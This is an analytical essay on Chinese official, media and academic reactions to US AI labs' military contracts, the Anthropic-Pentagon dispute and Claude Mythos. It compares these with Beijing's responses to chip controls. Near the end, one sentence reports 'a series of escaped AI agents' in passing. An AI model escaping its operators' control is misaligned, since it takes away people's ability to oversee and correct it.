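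The English and Chinese versions differ slightly. In Chinese, Jiang Bin objects to "pushing ahead with the militarisation of AI without limits", which is broader than the English and could cover the whole American programme. Only the English version adds that humans must control all relevant weapon systems, which suggests that the ministry was thinking of foreign readers, although a translator may have copied the clause from an older Chinese statement.

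News organisations emphasised different parts of the exchange. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* (2026) presented the remarks as a response to the Pentagon's demand for access. Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world* (2026) reported them alongside the blacklisting of Anthropic and the clearance of Grok for classified work. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) included both parts of the question but omitted the reference to *The Terminator*.

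The reporter asked about the Pentagon's demand and the two military operations together, so it is unclear from the answer whether Beijing would have commented on the demand alone.

### Mao Ning and the power grids

The foreign ministry's complaint published on 3 March relates more closely to the labs' military work. It concerned Pentagon talks with AI companies, reportedly about using AI to find weaknesses in China's power grids and other networks. Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the United States "the leading source of instability in cyberspace", and the ministry promised to protect China's networks "with all measures necessary".

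The Shenzhen TV reporter who asked the question quoted someone familiar with the Pentagon's position as calling the plan "a response to what's coming out of China". Each government was therefore describing its own cyber work as a reaction to the other's, much as the security dilemma would predict.

Mao complained about American AI and Chinese infrastructure five weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos, the model that later alarmed Beijing. A reported partnership between labs and the military prompted the complaint. This is some of the best evidence that military integration matters to Beijing separately from any one model.

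But Mao did not name any company, and she described the plan as part of a long history of American cyberattacks that began before AI. She would probably have given a similar answer if the Pentagon had held the same talks with an ordinary defence contractor.

### Little sign of a reaction in 2025

An official reaction to the contracts of June and July 2025 is much harder to find. None seems to have appeared in English-language coverage, though a PLA newspaper could easily have published one in Chinese.

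Chinese media did report the news. China Daily's Asian website ran a Reuters wire story, *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract* (2025), which quoted the Pentagon as saying that OpenAI would work on "both warfighting and enterprise domains". A spokesperson who wanted to denounce the contract could have cited the word "warfighting". The July announcement from CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's AI office, offered less to criticize, with phrases such as "agentic AI workflows" and "critical national security challenges".

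The technology business site TMTPost gave the deal more attention. In July 2025 Zhang called it OpenAI's most direct and sizeable engagement with the American government so far, and a sign that AI had moved from a purely commercial business to "a core element of national security". This is one business writer's opinion, though it is roughly what people who think the contracts matter would expect a Chinese reader to conclude.

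The Global Times had used much stronger language about a smaller event in January 2024, when OpenAI loosened its written ban on military use. Zhao and Ren's article ran under a headline about the American military's accelerating "collusion" with technology giants, with a subheading on whether OpenAI had opened Pandora's box. To show how closely data processing is linked to firing, they cited Ukrainian software that quickly tells artillery crews where Russian targets are. Readers of that article may have seen little new in a contract 17 months later.

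Silence in 2025 would be only weak evidence that Beijing was not worried. If, to use invented numbers, a worried Beijing had a 30% chance of protesting publicly and an unworried one had a 10% chance, the chance of silence would be 70% in the first case and 90% in the second. Silence would then lower an initial 50% estimate that Beijing was worried only to 44%.

Beijing also had reasons to keep quiet. The awards did not hurt any Chinese company. Washington was allowing sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again that July, and Beijing might have thought it a bad time to protest over a prototype contract.

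### Chinese commentary on the Anthropic dispute

Chinese writers had much more to say when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in 2026. The Atlantic Council surveyed articles on social media and in official and semi-official outlets. It did not report how many it read or how it chose them, so the survey shows which arguments were circulating in China but not how common each was.

Many of the writers enjoyed seeing a company so wary of China called a security risk by its own government. One outlet described "chaos at the heart of US tech governance".

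Several commentators thought Anthropic had brought the Pentagon dispute on itself. They argued that American labs describe AI as vital to national security to win contracts, favourable rules and protection from Chinese competitors, but that this description strengthens the state's claim to control AI. Some also pointed to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause training when a model reached certain danger thresholds. They took this as evidence that the state's priorities override company ethics, although the Pentagon dispute was about different limits.

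Others applied Washington's old accusation against Chinese companies to American ones, asking why anyone should trust American AI if the Pentagon could demand access to it. Gao Lingyun, a Chinese academic, said that "so-called 'national security'" had become a tool for making companies serve the government's interests.

None of the themes in the survey concerns a direct danger to China. The commentators wrote about who controls American AI, and seldom about what American forces might do with it in a war over Taiwan. They also tended to say the dispute exposed something that had long been true. That fits the view that most informed Chinese people already expected the Pentagon to get the models it wanted, and that the dispute made them more certain.

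Chinese newspapers gave more space to the military danger, though they didn't present it as a danger specifically to China. Yang's China Daily article *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* (2026) quoted Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who warned that the Pentagon's push could fuel a global AI arms race. He also thought that forced militarisation could blur the line between commercial and military technology until security reviews became "purely cosmetic". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that punishing a company for its safety limits teaches the rest of the industry to put contracts first.

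Sun also talked about public opposition to "unlimited militarization", two days before Jiang Bin objected to much the same thing in Chinese. The ministry and the newspaper may have been following a common line, but it is just as likely that both were describing a Pentagon demand widely called "unrestricted".

The Global Times relied on British reporting for its story about OpenAI's replacement deal. In *英媒:OpenAI与美军签约,ChatGPT卸载率激增* ("British media: OpenAI signs with the US military, ChatGPT uninstalls surge"), Yue reports that many users deleted the app and that Sam Altman apologised for an "opportunistic and sloppy" announcement. OpenAI then added an explicit ban on using its systems to monitor Americans. A Chinese reader would have learned that many Americans disliked the deal and that OpenAI's concession to them did not protect anyone in China.

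### The Fudan analysis of June 2026

*Drawing the Line*, Zhang Aoran's article for Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, gives a more careful response to the classified-network agreements of May 2026. It is unclear whether any ministry commented on the agreements.

Zhang Aoran mainly argues that commercial models are becoming a lasting part of American military infrastructure, because the armed forces are connecting them to cloud computing and operational data on classified networks.

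If that is right, cancelling one lab's contract should do little to reassure Beijing. When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, for example, the networks stayed and other companies' models took over. Adding a fifth or sixth supplier should not alarm Beijing much either. Any change in its view would have come mostly when it realised that the system was permanent, which may not have been when any contract was signed or cancelled.

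Zhang Aoran writes that limits on military AI come from the law, the contract and the company's own policy. These limits often conflict, because the law usually allows more than the company does and the military cares most about speed and finishing the mission. Once a model is on a classified network, the government decides how to use it. Fudan University points out that countries also have few ways to check what a private company's model is doing inside another country's secret systems, especially when a contractor such as Palantir has installed it.

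A foreign government therefore has to guess the extent of the labs' military work, and a cautious one will err toward a high estimate. Promises such as OpenAI's limits on autonomous weapons do little to reassure Beijing if it cannot verify them.

The article is restrained for a Chinese account of American military power. Zhang Aoran discusses the 28 February explosion at a school in Minab, Iran, which killed at least 165 people and which experts linked to American strikes. He says the public evidence is too thin to blame an AI system. He wants armed forces to record which model they used, what data it had, what it recommended, how people reviewed the recommendation and who authorised the strike. He also writes that China and the United States share the risks of faster military decisions, and that talk of one country's absolute lead obscures this.

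He worries about Washington sharing AI-generated target recommendations with NATO and its AUKUS partners, Britain and Australia. Allies may have different standards for reliability, data, human review and legal assessment, which he thinks would make it harder to assign responsibility in joint operations. He never claims that the agreements show a plan to attack China, and an American arms-control specialist could have made most of the same arguments.

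It comes from the same research centre as Jiang Tianjiao, so the two are not independent evidence of Chinese opinion.

### Fear or propaganda

The official statements can be read as a sign that Beijing now thinks worse of American intentions. The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use was new in 2026, and Jiang Bin objected specifically to that demand. Mao said China had raised its concern privately with the United States, which would suggest the concern is more than public messaging, but outsiders have only her word for it.

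The statements may instead be propaganda. In *PLA Watch #18* (2026), Morris, Gao and Cheng of the Asia Society call Beijing's criticism hypocritical because the PLA is developing the same kind of warfare and will almost certainly use it. The Atlantic Council thinks the commentary on Anthropic shows how the Chinese political system wants its own public to see the dispute. Jiang Bin also had an obvious foreign audience in the many governments that dislike both American military operations and autonomous weapons, and his call for rules centred on the United Nations would appeal to them.

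However, Beijing's hypocrisy is poor evidence that it isn't worried. Governments often fear weapons they are also building, and the fear is one reason they build them.

It is also hard to tell from the wording whether the defence ministry was frightened. It would have called for human control and condemned American military dominance even if it was calm and saw a chance to embarrass Washington. Jiang Bin also said China has always held its principles, but Chinese officials usually say this whether or not their position has changed.

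Articles written for Chinese officers are more useful evidence because they are aimed less at foreign opinion. By April 2026, Morris and colleagues saw a marked increase in PLA attention to AI-enabled warfare, and thought American operations in Iran had probably contributed. The Chinese writers wanted AI to help commanders observe, decide and act faster than an enemy. Some also warned of a "Tacitus Trap", in which repeated errors make officers distrust an AI system so much that they ignore it even when it is right.

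These officers seem to have learned from Iran what AI could do for a commander, as an earlier generation had learned from the Gulf War. That is evidence that American military use of AI influences the PLA, but the officers learned more about warfare than about Washington's intentions, and they learned it from the battlefield rather than from contracts.

Propaganda explains the language of the official statements fairly well, and real concern explains why the PLA was writing so much about the subject at the same time, so neither explanation makes the other less likely.

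Unofficial speakers can be blunter. ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) reports a September speech in Malaysia by Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank. He accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI" in everything from ballistic missiles to everyday software, and said China would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". By including everyday software, he came close to saying that ordinary American products are part of the threat. But Gao doesn't speak for the government, and he was promoting Chinese open-source models as the alternative.

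### What Beijing has done

Actions that require China to commit resources or make sacrifices would be more convincing than any of these statements. For example, China could start new military AI programmes, punish the labs that supply the Pentagon, or offer arms-control concessions it previously refused.

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether new PLA programmes were a response to the labs' contracts, because the PLA was already working on generative AI. On 17 June 2025, a day after the Pentagon announced OpenAI's award, the American security company Recorded Future published *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence. It concluded that the PLA had already designed generative AI systems for intelligence work and had probably bought some, and that the PLA and Chinese arms companies had very likely used foreign models to build them.

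Beijing is willing to sanction American military suppliers. In 2023 it put Lockheed Martin and a Raytheon subsidiary on its "unreliable entity" list for selling arms to Taiwan. But the sanctions it was considering against American AI companies in August 2026 were a response to possible American action against Chinese AI companies, not to the labs' work for the Pentagon.

A state television account did attack Anthropic that month, according to The Straits Times' *China defence minister urges nations to step up AI oversight*. It accused Claude of covert monitoring and of taking more user data than it should. Like Wu Xinbo's complaints, these are about spying on customers, and Anthropic would have faced them even without defence contracts.

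China's public position on arms control does not depend on the labs. On 15 June 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a United Nations meeting that military AI had become "an irreversible trend", according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). His remark implies that he wants rules on military AI rather than for the United States to give it up, which is consistent with Jiang Bin's silence about contracts.

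Trump and Xi's discussion of human control in Shenzhen that November looks more like a change in Beijing's position. By then, though, Chinese officials had seen the Iran war, Mythos and a series of escaped AI agents, any of which could have made human control seem more urgent. The state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian did not include the labs' military work among the topics it listed for the November AI dialogue.

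Bargaining over military AI would also be difficult in practice. Sun told Yang that AI is not a single weapon that inspectors can count, and that commercial and military secrecy make it even harder to verify. Beijing might therefore not know what to ask for, even if it were badly frightened.

### Chips, Mythos and military work compared

Beijing's responses to the chip controls, Mythos and the labs' military work differ in who spoke, how specific the statements were and what China did.

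| | Chip controls | Claude Mythos | Labs' military work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most senior figure | Xi, who agreed to the truce that suspended the mineral bans | Chen Yixin, minister of state security | Chen on AI in the Iran war; Defence Minister Dong Jun on military misuse of AI |
| How specific | Ministries criticise particular rules and describe the damage | Chen names the model | Jiang Bin and Mao Ning name no lab or contract; Mao discusses a reported plan to probe Chinese power grids |
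| Action | Mineral bans, limits on Nvidia purchases, support for Chinese chipmakers | Plans for possible sanctions, private interest in arms control | Diplomatic protests, by Mao's account; any PLA response is secret |

Dong is senior enough to show that Beijing takes military AI seriously, but his speech was vague. At the Xiangshan Forum in Beijing on 16 September, he urged countries to hold security dialogues on AI, outer space and the deep sea, and to share experience in assessing risks. The Straits Times account of the speech includes nothing about American companies. Chinese and American negotiators were due to meet in New York that weekend, so he had a reason to be polite.

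The chip controls drew by far the most action from Beijing, partly because it had an obvious way to retaliate, with export restrictions of its own. Its natural response to American military AI is to develop its own military AI, which the PLA was already doing and mostly keeps secret. Comparing visible actions may therefore understate the importance of the contracts.

Mythos is a fairer comparison, because Beijing had no obvious way to retaliate against a model either. A Chinese minister named Mythos in public within about five months. The labs' military contracts have been public for more than three times as long, and no Chinese minister appears to have named one. This suggests that Beijing worries more about capability than about the contracts.

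This evidence is not conclusive. Chen's ministry deals with hacking, which Mythos does well, whereas the PLA deals with American war plans and has more reason to keep its assessment private. A model also has a name and published test results, so officials can be more precise about it than about contracts whose terms are mostly secret.

Mao Ning's complaint about a reported military use of AI against specific Chinese targets was more direct than anything Jiang Bin or Dong said about military AI in general. This suggests that Beijing's response depends partly on whether a specific use is aimed at China. Clearer evidence of how Beijing sees the labs' military work may not emerge until one of their contracts is found to mention China.
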